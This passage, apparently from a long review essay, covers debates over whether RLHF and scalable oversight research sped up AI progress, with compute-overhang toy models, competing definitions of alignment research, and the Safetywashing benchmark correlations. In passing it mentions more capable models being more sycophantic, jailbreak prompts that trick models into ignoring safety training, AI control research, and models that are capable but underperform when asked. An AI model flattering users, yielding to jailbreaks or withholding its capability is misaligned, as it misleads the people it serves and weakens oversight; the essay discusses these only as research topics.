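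He took more seriously another objection, that human feedback can never lead to a safe system. If that were true, most of the benefits he listed would not be real, and he said this would be a powerful argument against the work. He did not believe it, because most of the predicted failures appear only at some unknown point above human ability, and nobody had tested whether simple countermeasures would prevent deception.

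On acceleration, he answered that RLHF had little commercial importance so far and that companies would have adopted it once it became important. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten. He put the effect at a few tenths of a percent, or perhaps a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is about four days, and they fit his estimate of under 1% for a much larger safety field.

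Christiano also mentioned a weakness in his own case. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they needed models roughly 100 times larger. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others for a few years and worked on ideas that suited small models. This supports Ngo's later complaint that RLHF was supposed to be a first step towards better oversight but, to a first approximation, the next step "never came".

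### How much of ChatGPT was RLHF?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano published the retrospective, was baffled by the claim that RLHF had little commercial importance. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3, which had been available for well over a year, and ChatGPT, which had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

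Christiano answered that ChatGPT had revealed abilities people had overlooked. OpenAI had improved the underlying model since GPT-3, designed the new product for conversation and made it easy to try. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had nearly the same effect. Another commenter agreed that a free, convenient chat window explained most of the excitement.

Three pieces of evidence bear on this, but none isolates the effect of RLHF. The first is InstructGPT. Ngo cites the 1.3-billion-parameter result against Christiano, and wrongly adds in brackets that the larger model had received supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues used the original GPT-3 for that comparison. In a better test from the same paper, labellers preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time over a 175-billion-parameter model that had only imitated human examples. Reinforcement learning clearly improved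 on imitation, but a small improvement that nearly everyone notices could produce the same percentage as a large one.

The second is a pair of OpenAI models from 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the responses that human reviewers had rated highest, and used RLHF to train text-davinci-003, which it released days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. A commenter who had tested the older model in conversation found ChatGPT much better. The two models may also have differed in their other training data.

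The third is Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft launched in its Bing search engine in early 2023. It became notorious for hostile replies, and Habryka took it to show what happens without RLHF. But the writer Gwern was guessing when he claimed that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and another commenter thought Microsoft had trained the model badly. Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Another comment suggested that RLHF may do little to improve a model's good answers and much more to prevent bad ones. That would explain how RLHF could have modest test results but a large commercial effect, because a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot cares a lot about its worst answers.

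Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the size of the effect than their first exchange suggested. Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200–500 billion a year, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2–5% to that.

| Estimate | What it measures | AI progress brought forward by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | A 2–5% rise in total investment | 1–2 weeks |
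| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The extra investment and racing that followed ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher partly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does. He also worried that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the smaller companies, and that two such large competitors would make regulation harder. Even 16 weeks would use up less than a third of the one-year margin in Soares's toy model. But both men were guessing within weeks of the launch, before most of the investment that followed.

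Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether others would have done the work anyway. Christiano was confident that Schulman's team would have built something as good as RLHF. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might not have pursued RLHF if Christiano had argued that it would speed up commercial use. A third commenter argued that RLHF research was neutral if others would have done it anyway and harmful if they would not. Christiano rejected both claims, arguing that doing something earlier or differently has effects even if others would eventually have done it, and that a harmful side effect still has to be weighed against the benefits.

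### Ngo's charge

In *What just happened?* Ngo extends the criticism from RLHF to the whole period. He argues that people who called themselves alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic first scaled up language models and then added RLHF, on the grounds that safety research needs capable models. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, but he did not criticise OpenAI's strategy in public while he worked there. Ngo thinks this lent Christiano's credibility to the strategy.

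Ngo's most interesting objection is to the defence that someone else would have done it. In 2022 the groups closest to releasing something like ChatGPT were at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and people with a stated interest in safety were deeply involved in all three. If any one of them would have launched a chat assistant within a few months of the others, each could truthfully say that its own restraint would have changed little. But the defence could still fail for the community they all belonged to, because the delay might have been much longer if all three had held back.

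It is unclear how long the joint delay would have been. Google, Facebook and many universities were also working on AI, and one commenter estimated that the community had sped up progress by at most two to four years in total. That would still be far more than anything in the table.

Ngo says that knowing whether the acceleration was bad would take a kind of large-scale reasoning about consequences that he cannot do reliably, and he doubts that anyone else in the field can. He is confident, however, that people who keep producing the opposite of what they say they want, a pattern he calls pessimization, should not be trusted with great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them to account.

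He suspects that money, prestige and a wish to matter led many of them to arguments that suited them, and says that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He finds Christiano's retrospective defensive, and considers it suspicious that the original text did not mention ChatGPT. He is inferring other people's motives, and some of the evidence suggests different ones. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to work on theory. He and Jacob Hilton, one of the WebGPT researchers, both moved to a small alignment organisation, which a commenter thought surprising if status drove them. Ngo replied that the rewards of working for a famous employer diminish after a few years.

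Commenters objected that Ngo had not weighed the harms of acceleration against the benefits of the research. The people he criticises mostly believed that acceleration is bad but that other benefits can outweigh it, so one commenter argued that he needs this comparison to show that they went wrong by their own standards. Ngo agreed that he could not show that the harms would outweigh the benefits in an honest comparison, because their case depends on counterfactuals that are very hard to evaluate. The same difficulty limits his criticism, since if nobody can check what would have happened without RLHF, nobody can show that the world would have been safer.

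Ngo said Yudkowsky's praise for the summarisation work might shift him from thinking the research had gone wrong in a predictable way to thinking it was a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

The discussion did make the question of harm more precise. One commenter found it implausible that alignment was in a worse state, at any given level of capability, than if the safety community had never existed, but plausible that the community had done worse than it could have with an obvious alternative, such as refusing capabilities work and staying out of the AI companies. These views are compatible, and much of the argument between Ngo and his critics is about which comparison to use.

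### The overhang argument

Christiano argued that acceleration could be partly good because it reduces overhang, the stock of unused resources that could later make progress abrupt. If researchers avoid RLHF, he wrote, people will underestimate AI for longer, so progress will be slower now but faster later, when investors realise what they have missed. He would prefer the training runs that produce transformative AI to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because the higher price leaves less room for a sudden increase in spending. He thought such effects cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of slowing down.

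Ngo objected that, under the simplest model of progress, people who start sooner get further. One of his commenters replied that this misreads the argument. Both sides agree that an early start brings powerful AI sooner, but the argument is that progress will then be slower *at each level of capability*, because the world reaches that level when less computing power exists. Slower progress is valuable if the months just before AI becomes dangerous are the most useful, because researchers can then study realistic systems and governments can see what is coming.

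A toy example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that the computing power used for AI doubles every two years, whatever alignment researchers do. Suppose also that the last stage, from almost dangerous systems to dangerous ones, takes a fixed amount of computing, equal to all that AI companies will use in 2030 and 2031. With an early start, the last stage begins in January 2030 and lasts 24 months. With a late start, it begins two years later, when twice as much computing power is available, and lasts about 14 months.

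| Scenario | Last stage begins | Length | Dangerous AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early start | January 2030 | 24 months | January 2032 |
| Late start | January 2032 | 14 months | March 2033 |
| Early start that draws in investment and doubles computing power | January 2030 | 14 months | March 2031 |
| Late start with the same doubling | January 2032 | 8 months | August 2032 |
| Early start, with software progress that cuts the computing needed to a quarter | January 2030 | 8 months | August 2030 |
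| Late start with the same software progress | January 2032 | 4 months | May 2032 |

In the first two rows, the early start adds 10 months to the last stage and removes 24 months from the time before it. The early start is worthwhile only if a month in the last stage is worth at least 2.4 earlier months. Christiano could accept that ratio because he expected most effective safety work to happen when researchers have nearly dangerous systems to study, but Soares could not, because his serial research needs calendar time and gains nothing from better models.

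The example assumed that an early start does not change the supply of computing power, which is hard to believe after ChatGPT. Ngo cites figures showing that AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now spend more on equipment and buildings than the world invests in producing oil and gas. If an early start doubles computing power and a late start does not, the last stage takes 14 months either way, so the early start only loses two years.

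Defenders answer that the investment boom would have come whenever the race began, and would have been steeper if the race had begun later. The fourth row gives a simple version of this, in which the boom is equally large after a late start. The early start then adds about 6 months to the last stage, so each of those months would have to be worth nearly four earlier ones. Another commenter thought chip factories are already at capacity. If so, more money cannot produce many more chips soon, which would help the argument.

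A different challenge is that AI systems may improve AI software so quickly that the supply of chips hardly changes in the meantime, as some researchers expect. Ngo argues that if these researchers are right, all the work that people justified as reducing the hardware overhang was moving the world directly towards that outcome. Critics replied that even this kind of progress would be slower with fewer chips. The last two rows suggest that both sides are partly right. The early start still makes the final stage almost twice as long, but it adds less than 4 months and loses 24 earlier ones, so each added month would have to be worth more than six earlier months to justify it.

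One commenter added that software-driven progress now seems likely to come when hardware spending is growing fastest, so early work would have used up the overhang at about the worst possible time.

More broadly, Ngo complains that people apply the argument to whatever they want to speed up. The argument requires some resource to stay scarce, but people concerned about safety have used it or similar reasoning to defend faster algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness of AI, which leaves little that could hold progress back. He also remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the compute overhang. When Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, he concluded that the argument had been insincere. Marks, who finds most of Christiano's other reasons solid in retrospect, told Ngo that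 the overhang arguments now seem "bad or half-baked".

### Ways the present could be worse

Marks told Ngo that he would have made most of the same choices as Christiano, so he took the charge personally. He said he should abandon a policy like his own if it had made things worse, but he did not think Ngo had shown that it had. He expects almost any progress on alignment to speed up commercial use, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. Evidence of acceleration is therefore little help in judging whether the work did harm until someone also counts the benefits, which in his view Ngo had assumed to be close to zero.

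To show that they might not be, Marks described three ways in which the present could be worse:

- AI systems as capable as today's could cause a great deal of havoc, and mostly do not because they refrain from it, with some help from safeguards.
- AI systems might not produce a stream of ordinary language that roughly narrates their thoughts and that people can easily monitor.
- They might be excellent at goals with a simple score, such as making money, but nearly useless for gathering information, investigating how AI systems behave or helping with alignment research.

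Ngo agreed that many things have gone much better than expected, but he attributed most of them to ways in which "we got lucky" and warned that a good outcome doesn't show the strategy was good. Marks accepted that there had been plenty of luck and that it was important to separate it from the results of safety work.

Today's models refrain from harm partly because developers train them to, and that training descends from InstructGPT and the early assistants. This is the best candidate for a real benefit of that work, although commercial developers would also have had reason to stop their products from causing trouble. The models' readable stream of thought comes more from the choice to build AI on language models. Marks thinks all three advantages probably come largely from that choice.

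Alignment researchers also had a part in the choice. Ngo recalls people at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer route to AGI than the company's work on reinforcement learning, so speeding them up would be good for safety. He doubts they were sincere, because anyone afraid of reinforcement learning should have hesitated to pioneer RLHF. If safety-minded researchers brought language models forward by years, they are partly responsible both for the race and for its use of systems whose reasoning people can often read. They deserve little blame or credit if the industry would have arrived at language models at about the same time without them.

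## Attempts to define and measure the line between alignment and capabilities

The arguments about restraint and about RLHF both depend on being able to tell alignment research from capabilities research. Researchers have tried to define the difference by a project's effects, its approach or its researchers' motives, and one group has tried to measure it.

### Why effects are a poor guide

In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo rejects the obvious way to classify research, which is by how much it makes AI systems more aligned or more capable. His first reason is that nobody can reliably predict these effects, because important results often connect fields in ways that researchers discover only during the work. Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led him to principles that govern all life, and Ngo expects a real breakthrough in understanding neural networks to be useful in just as many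 ways.

He gives several examples from alignment itself. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, lets researchers inspect a model's reasoning, but also steer the model towards better performance. Methods for getting a model to reveal what it knows could expose dishonesty, or extract what AlphaFold, DeepMind's model of protein structure, has learned about protein folding. He expects developers to use scalable oversight to improve training data, and cites a finding that AI critics caught hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless.

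Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more of the existing research they consider useless or harmful. Yudkowsky takes this view of most of the research, while Christiano has defended work on RLHF and language-model agents. Two people could therefore agree on exactly what a project will do and still classify it differently.

Ngo argues that most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research. He calls it applications research because it improves performance in a narrow area and is unlikely to generalise far. Counting all of it as capabilities research makes alignment researchers look more outnumbered than they are.

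### Sorting research by its approach

Ngo proposes judging research by two features visible before the results are known. One is whether it focuses on the worst case. Most machine learning research aims to improve average performance, but alignment researchers worry about misbehaviour that may be very rare and may occur only when a model expects to get away with it. Ngo compares this to computer security. Any software engineer could in principle build a secure system, but this seldom happens unless security is some team's main priority.

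The other feature is whether the research tries to understand how models think. Ngo first distinguishes engineering, which aims to make things work, from science, which aims to understand them. But he finds "science" too broad, since a better understanding of optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network during training, would mainly produce better optimisers. So he borrows a distinction from psychology. Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner studied only what animals and people did, and Skinner described language as a set of learned responses. Noam Chomsky objected that this could not explain how people handle sentences they have never encountered. Psychologists eventually studied thought and behaviour together, and Ngo expects AI research to need the same change.

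Combining the two features gives a grid, with an intermediate "pessimistic" column between the average and the worst case:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling up models | RLHF | Adversarial robustness: withstanding inputs designed to cause mistakes |
| **Science of behaviour** | Study of optimisers | Scalable oversight | AI control: staying safe even if a model works against its developers |
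| **Science of cognition** | Finding where a network represents familiar concepts | Working out the mechanisms inside a network | Agent foundations: mathematical theory of intelligent agents |

Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom-right corner and capabilities research as work near the top-left. He places everything else on a spectrum between them and would like more researchers to move towards the alignment end.

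Scalable oversight is in the exact centre of the grid, so the grid doesn't settle whether the disputed field counts as alignment or capabilities. It is more useful for comparing individual oversight projects. A team that only wants cleaner labels is close to engineering for the average case. A team that trains debaters to cheat and studies when the judge notices is further to the right, and a team that studies how the debaters internally represent a lie is further down.

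The grid does not show how much a project will speed up AI. Agent foundations is in the alignment corner, yet MIRI kept its work on the subject secret because it might advance capabilities. Ngo lists this among his examples of unpredictable effects. He supports the two features with analogies to security and psychology rather than a record of which past projects helped, and he acknowledges that the placement of each field is subjective. When a commenter said that moving people from scalable oversight to agent foundations might be harmful, Ngo agreed that feasibility should also count.

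A later review of *Defining alignment research* supported its general direction but proposed different features. The reviewer preferred to judge research by whether it explains an underlying mechanism, since a study can examine a network's internals and still report only that changing some setting improves the score. The reviewer also suggested replacing the worst-case feature with robustness, meaning whether a method is good enough when even one failure is unacceptable, or works only if people can fix each failure and try again.

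The reviewer added two more features. One is whether research deals with both the AI system and the people it is being aligned with, who are often confused about what they want. The other is precision, preferably mathematical, although precise work can still be shallow. The scaling laws, for instance, predict performance accurately without explaining it. By these standards, much oversight research does well on the human side, because it studies how people judge, but less well on robustness, because its experiments usually report average accuracy.

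The reviewer accepted that a lot of research will serve both alignment and capabilities, whatever its features, but still preferred certain kinds, arguing that the alternatives are often enough to advance capabilities but unlikely to be enough to solve alignment.

### Sorting research by its motive

One commenter on Ngo's essay offered a simpler definition, that research is alignment research if it mainly aims to make AI systems aligned. Researchers know their own goals better than the long-term effects of their work. The commenter mainly wanted a way to urge people to stop asking how to build AGI and start asking how to make it safe.

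Ngo replied with two difficult cases. Someone may build a frontier model mainly to have something to study for alignment, and he suspected that part of Anthropic's scaling team thinks this way. Under the commenter's definition, that work is alignment research. The second case was Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's early work on the mechanisms inside networks and may work largely out of curiosity. Ngo thought Olah had done more for alignment than almost anyone, but under this definition a person could read all of Olah's papers and still not know whether they were alignment research. Ngo also feared that funders would start rewarding people for professing the right beliefs.

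The commenter answered that curiosity-driven work is basic science, and that funders should judge whether a proposal looks useful, whatever its author's motives. That is sensible, but it again requires funders to predict the work's effects. Another participant considered Olah's work, the example Ngo had chosen, approximately irrelevant to alignment, which shows how much researchers disagree about what is useful.

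### A strict definition

Some people think the line is clear and that others have blurred it by using the word "alignment" loosely. In a forum discussion, someone asked whether alignment and capabilities are distinct, given that debate had improved a judge's accuracy at classifying images. A commenter replied that the people who coined the term "alignment" were worried about human extinction. In its original, strict sense, the term covers only methods that continue to work once AI systems are much more capable than people and human organisations. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is far better than people at chess but doesn't know that someone could switch off its computer. A method that makes such a system behave well may not work on a system that does know this.

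The strict definition helps prevent the common exaggeration of treating a company's work to make its chatbot politer and more obedient as progress on the problem that worried the field's founders. In *What just happened?*, Ngo predicts that most work on grading tasks whose answers are hard to check will produce valuable training data for current models but will not scale to much more capable ones. If this prediction is right, most of that work would not meet the strict definition.

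The definition is much harder to apply to a project that has not yet started. Debate would qualify if refuting a lie remained easier than telling one when the debaters were far more intelligent than the judge. Researchers study debate partly to find out whether that is true, so they cannot classify the project until they have its results. RLHF is also hard to classify, because few people expect it to be enough for superhuman systems, but Christiano valued it as a step towards methods that might be.

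The definition could instead cover work that aims at methods of this kind. Scalable oversight would then qualify, because its founders designed it for tasks beyond human judgement, but the definition would again depend on researchers' motives. Neither version excludes work that also advances capabilities, since a method that reliably supervises a superhuman system would also be very useful for training one.

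For this reason, another commenter suggested dropping the two labels and listing a project's effects on each risk. For scalable oversight, the list would include a lower chance that AI systems learn the wrong goals, but also earlier misuse and arms races. Such a list shows the trade-off, though someone still has to estimate each effect.

### Measuring the overlap

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such arguments with data. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. Hendrycks, whose rule is that safety researchers should avoid raising general capabilities, contributed the idea for the study.

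They first collected the scores of many language models on 12 capabilities benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varied most across the models. This sum is a model's capabilities score. Among the 26 chat models, it accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results.

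Third, they ranked the models twice, once by capabilities score and once by score on a safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer.

Here is a small invented example with five models and only two capabilities benchmarks:

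| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 | −1.81 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 20 | −0.82 | 42 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 15 | −0.48 | 38 | 70 |
| D | 60 | 45 | 0.98 | 55 | 50 |
| E | 70 | 65 | 2.13 | 61 | 45 |

With two positively correlated benchmarks, the capabilities score is the sum of the two rescaled results divided by √2. Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's rank on the capabilities score and its rank on the safety test. On truthfulness, only models B and C swap places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 90%, which means the test ranks these models much as a capabilities test would. On jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, Σ*d*² is 24 and the correlation is −20%,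 so the ranking does not resemble the capabilities ranking.

About half of the real safety benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to capabilities. These are the main results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
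| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as graded by an AI model | 79% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between two models | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33% |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −28% to −43% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
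| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

Ren and colleagues found similar results for training computation, which had a correlation of 92% with models' scores on QuALITY and 77% with their scores on GPQA, the two benchmarks chosen to represent scalable oversight. They concluded that many oversight methods tend to be repackaged ways of raising general capabilities. Their case against the field was that it works on capabilities bottlenecks that arise late in AI development, when human labels are no longer good enough to train on. They also listed the opposing argument that nobody could supervise superhuman systems without scalable oversight.

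To show what counts as a high correlation, they noted that capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. That comparison is slightly too favorable to their thesis, because a combined score usually correlates more strongly with each test than the tests do with one another. A score that explains 71% of the variation typically has a correlation of about 84% with the benchmarks that make it up, since 0.84² is about 0.71. By this standard, GPQA and MT-Bench are slightly less typical of capabilities than an ordinary capabilities benchmark, and QuALITY is slightly more typical, but all three still clearly belong with the capabilities benchmarks.

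All these figures come from an earlier generation of models, such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral. The correlations can change when developers change how they train models. One test, built from examples that fooled older language models, seems to have measured something distinct from capabilities at first, but by 2024 its correlation with capabilities was 82%. Ren and colleagues therefore recommended repeating the measurements regularly. When one of these researchers cited the results in the 2026 discussion of Ngo's essay, a reader asked for data on models from 2025 and 2026.

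### What a high correlation shows

A high correlation means that ordinary progress in AI has gone along with higher scores on the benchmark. A company that reports a better TruthfulQA score for a larger model has therefore given little evidence of special work on safety. Ren and colleagues also argue that safety researchers should focus on problems that will remain as models grow, because capabilities researchers are likely to reduce the others anyway.

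But the correlation compares different models, so it cannot show why a particular model improved. Suppose an oversight method raises model C's truthfulness from 38 to 50 in the example and leaves its knowledge and mathematics unchanged. This is a pure safety gain, yet it moves C above B in truthfulness, so the truthfulness ranking now matches the capabilities ranking and the correlation rises from 90% to 100%.

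The correlations for QuALITY and GPQA, which are both sets of questions, are based on how well a model answers by itself. An oversight experiment usually measures how much better a judge does with some form of help. Khan and colleagues, for example, took their stories from QuALITY but measured how much more accurate people became after following a debate. The 89% correlation doesn't show how much of that gain came from debate. It would, however, be a good reason to distrust anyone who trained a model with debate and presented its higher QuALITY score as a safety result.

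Ren and colleagues made a similar distinction when they examined calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two parts:

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy), averaged over the levels of confidence.

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration, and a lower score is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and it scores 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but always reports 85% confidence is worse calibrated, yet it scores 0.0575 because it makes few mistakes. Across language models, the Brier score had a 96% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20% for a measure based on the first part alone. The researchers accepted that the Brier score may be a fair way to compare calibration methods on the same model.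 Oversight experiments that hold the models fixed can be defended on the same grounds.

Ren and colleagues reply that such rules tend to break down once a benchmark becomes popular. Their example is BBQ, a test of social bias that includes questions with clear answers as a contrast to the ambiguous ones that test for bias. Scores on the clear questions had a 77% correlation with capabilities, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety measure. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks that exclude capabilities by design. For oversight, that could mean reporting how much a method improves the judge's accuracy over a simpler form of help, instead of the final accuracy.

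The argument that progress will solve the correlated problems is also weaker than it looks. The chat models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the data do not show what would happen if developers stopped alignment work and only scaled up. Among base models, which lack that training, the MT-Bench correlation was lower, at 64%. The main worry behind scalable oversight is that human supervision will fail at some level of capability that these models had not reached.

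The researchers also stressed that a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is valuable. A benchmark that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero. The negative correlations are more informative because they identify problems that grew as models improved. More capable models were more sycophantic, which fits the concern that people reward answers they like. They also knew more that could help someone build a weapon. Overall risk can therefore rise even when models become more truthful.

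Ren and colleagues concluded more broadly that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which safety work is distinct from capabilities. They compared arguments for and against each area with the correlations, except for weapons knowledge, where they skipped the arguments because the negative correlation was obvious. They did not test anyone's predictions. Their data are a good reason to check a benchmark before calling it a safety measure, but a weaker reason to dismiss a whole field because of the question sets it uses.

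### What alignment researchers think

Most alignment researchers seem to reject the strictest policy on capabilities. In spring 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 of them. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported the results, and the company's later essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, gave approximate percentages. About 70% disagreed somewhat or strongly that "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done". About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be much more hostile to capabilities work than the survey found.

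Both statements are extreme. Almost any research might advance capabilities, so someone very worried about acceleration could still disagree with them. Weighing safety progress against acceleration, as Christiano does, would lead someone to disagree however much weight they gave acceleration, as long as a tiny risk could be worth taking. The survey is good evidence against an absolute ban, but provides little evidence of how much acceleration the respondents would accept.

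The sample is also limited because Berg and colleagues recruited nearly everyone through a post on the forum LessWrong, offering to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more, although 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and the error here could be larger because respondents chose to take part.

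Roughly two-thirds of respondents also supported pausing or slowing AI development. Berg and colleagues suggest that respondents think capabilities research is moving so fast that alignment work can add little to it. That would explain both answers, and it resembles Christiano's estimate of a small effect. But the survey did not collect reasons, and some respondents may have thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

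### A negative alignment tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further and treats a gain in capability as an advantage. It proposes that some methods have a *negative* alignment tax, because the properties that make a system aligned also make it more capable. People usually describe a tax of zero, meaning no disadvantage to making a system aligned, as the best possible case.

The essay's main example is RLHF, since even companies with little interest in existential risk use it. The essay also quotes Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, in which alignment training reduced the capabilities of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but improved those of larger ones. Another example is rewarding a model for each step of its reasoning instead of only for the final answer. The essay cites OpenAI's o1 as the strongest evidence that this improves both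 safety and performance, but a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it trained o1 this way.

The practical argument, which also motivates work on debate, is that safety methods have to be competitive. Ideally, a method would remove the existential risk and improve performance so much that nobody could compete without it. Hendrycks's rule would steer safety researchers away from such a method. The disagreement comes mostly from different views on whether AI progress can still slow down. The essay treats the pressure towards more capable systems as practically inescapable, but it still warns against pressing ahead with capabilities work while there are no strong examples of methods that improve both safety and performance in this way.

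Commenters disputed how the essay counted the alignment tax. One argued that RLHF trains a model to be both helpful and harmless, and that a company could drop the harmlessness training and probably end up with a more capable model. On this view, harmlessness training still carries a tax, which is hidden by the effects of helpfulness training. The essay's defenders replied that RLHF does far more to a model than add a few refusals.

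Another commenter said the comparison should be with the best alternative use of the money. Suppose a model scores 60 on some test, $10 million of alignment training raises this to 63, and the same money spent on more data would have raised it to 66. The tax is −3 points compared with doing nothing but +3 compared with buying more data, so a company that cares only about performance will buy the data.

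Another objection is that making current models more useful doesn't necessarily make safe AI easier to build. Alignment research might improve every product while a dangerous superhuman system remains much easier to build than a safe one, in which case the alignment tax that matters for survival would still be positive. The essay's defenders accepted this point and said they were interested only in methods that would also help make superhuman systems safe. RLHF shows that a safety method can spread because it is profitable, but not that a profitable method will be enough for superhuman systems.

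### Ngo gives up on the label

By 2026 Ngo had stopped trying to salvage the distinction. In *What just happened?* he concludes that "alignment research" had become too corrupted to serve as a rallying cry. He thinks the term "AI safety" is even worse and now mainly describes a social group. Part of his complaint is about Anthropic's standard of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. He thinks work on helpfulness merged alignment with capabilities, and much of the work on harmlessness merged alignment with political control of models' output.

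Ngo still considers the alignment problem real and extremely important, and he thinks most progress on it comes from people close to the alignment community. But he no longer wants to promote the field as a whole or rely on its consensus about which research will help. Marks, who defends much of the work that Ngo attacks, also doubts that "alignment" and "capabilities" mark a natural division.

In the comments, Ngo sorted research into types to explain how he thinks the label lost its meaning. Type 1 work deals directly with the hard parts of alignment, type 2 work aims to produce more type 1 work, type 3 work aims to produce more type 2 work, and so on. In what he calls a very stylized account, Christiano's early theory of amplification was type 1, RLHF at OpenAI was type 2, and Amodei's scaling of language models to support such research was type 3. At each step, people began to treat the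 more distant work as a central example of alignment. Ngo calls the scheme blunt but better than anything the field used. Researchers who use it have to say how many steps separate their project from the problem, although they would still disagree about which parts of the problem are hard.

His new standard is that research is robustly valuable insofar as it seeks deep scientific understanding and comes from people of high integrity. The first half continues his 2024 argument. The second partly reverses it, because in 2024 he objected to definitions that depend on the researcher and cannot be checked by reading the paper. By integrity he does not mean good motives, and he warns that it is very different from altruism, but readers cannot check for it in a paper either.

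## Where oversight experiments depend on capabilities measurements

A scalable oversight experiment needs a supervisor who is weaker than the system they supervise, so researchers have to measure how well each does alone. Researchers often also need to know how well the system could do with perfect supervision. These are all capabilities measurements, and changing one can change what an experiment appears to show about oversight.

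### Sandwiching

In the early 2020s, researchers who wanted to study how to supervise broadly superhuman systems had no such systems to work with. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a substitute called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts judge the result at the end. One of Cotra's examples is medical advice. A language model was trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on many outdated and false claims, and people with no medical training have to get only the good advice out of it.

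In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version at Anthropic. Their definition of misalignment on a task requires first measuring how well the model can do that task. They call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as some fine-tuning or a few worked examples in the prompt, makes it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable but performs poorly when someone simply asks it to do the task.

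Participants answered multiple-choice questions with and without help from a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Others came from QuALITY and were about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
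| Model, best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tests, people using the model scored about 18 percentage points higher than the model did when asked directly, but only about 10 points higher than the model did with the best prompt tested. A better prompt might have reduced the advantage further. To measure how much the people contributed, the researchers had to look for the best way to get answers from the model, which capabilities researchers also do.

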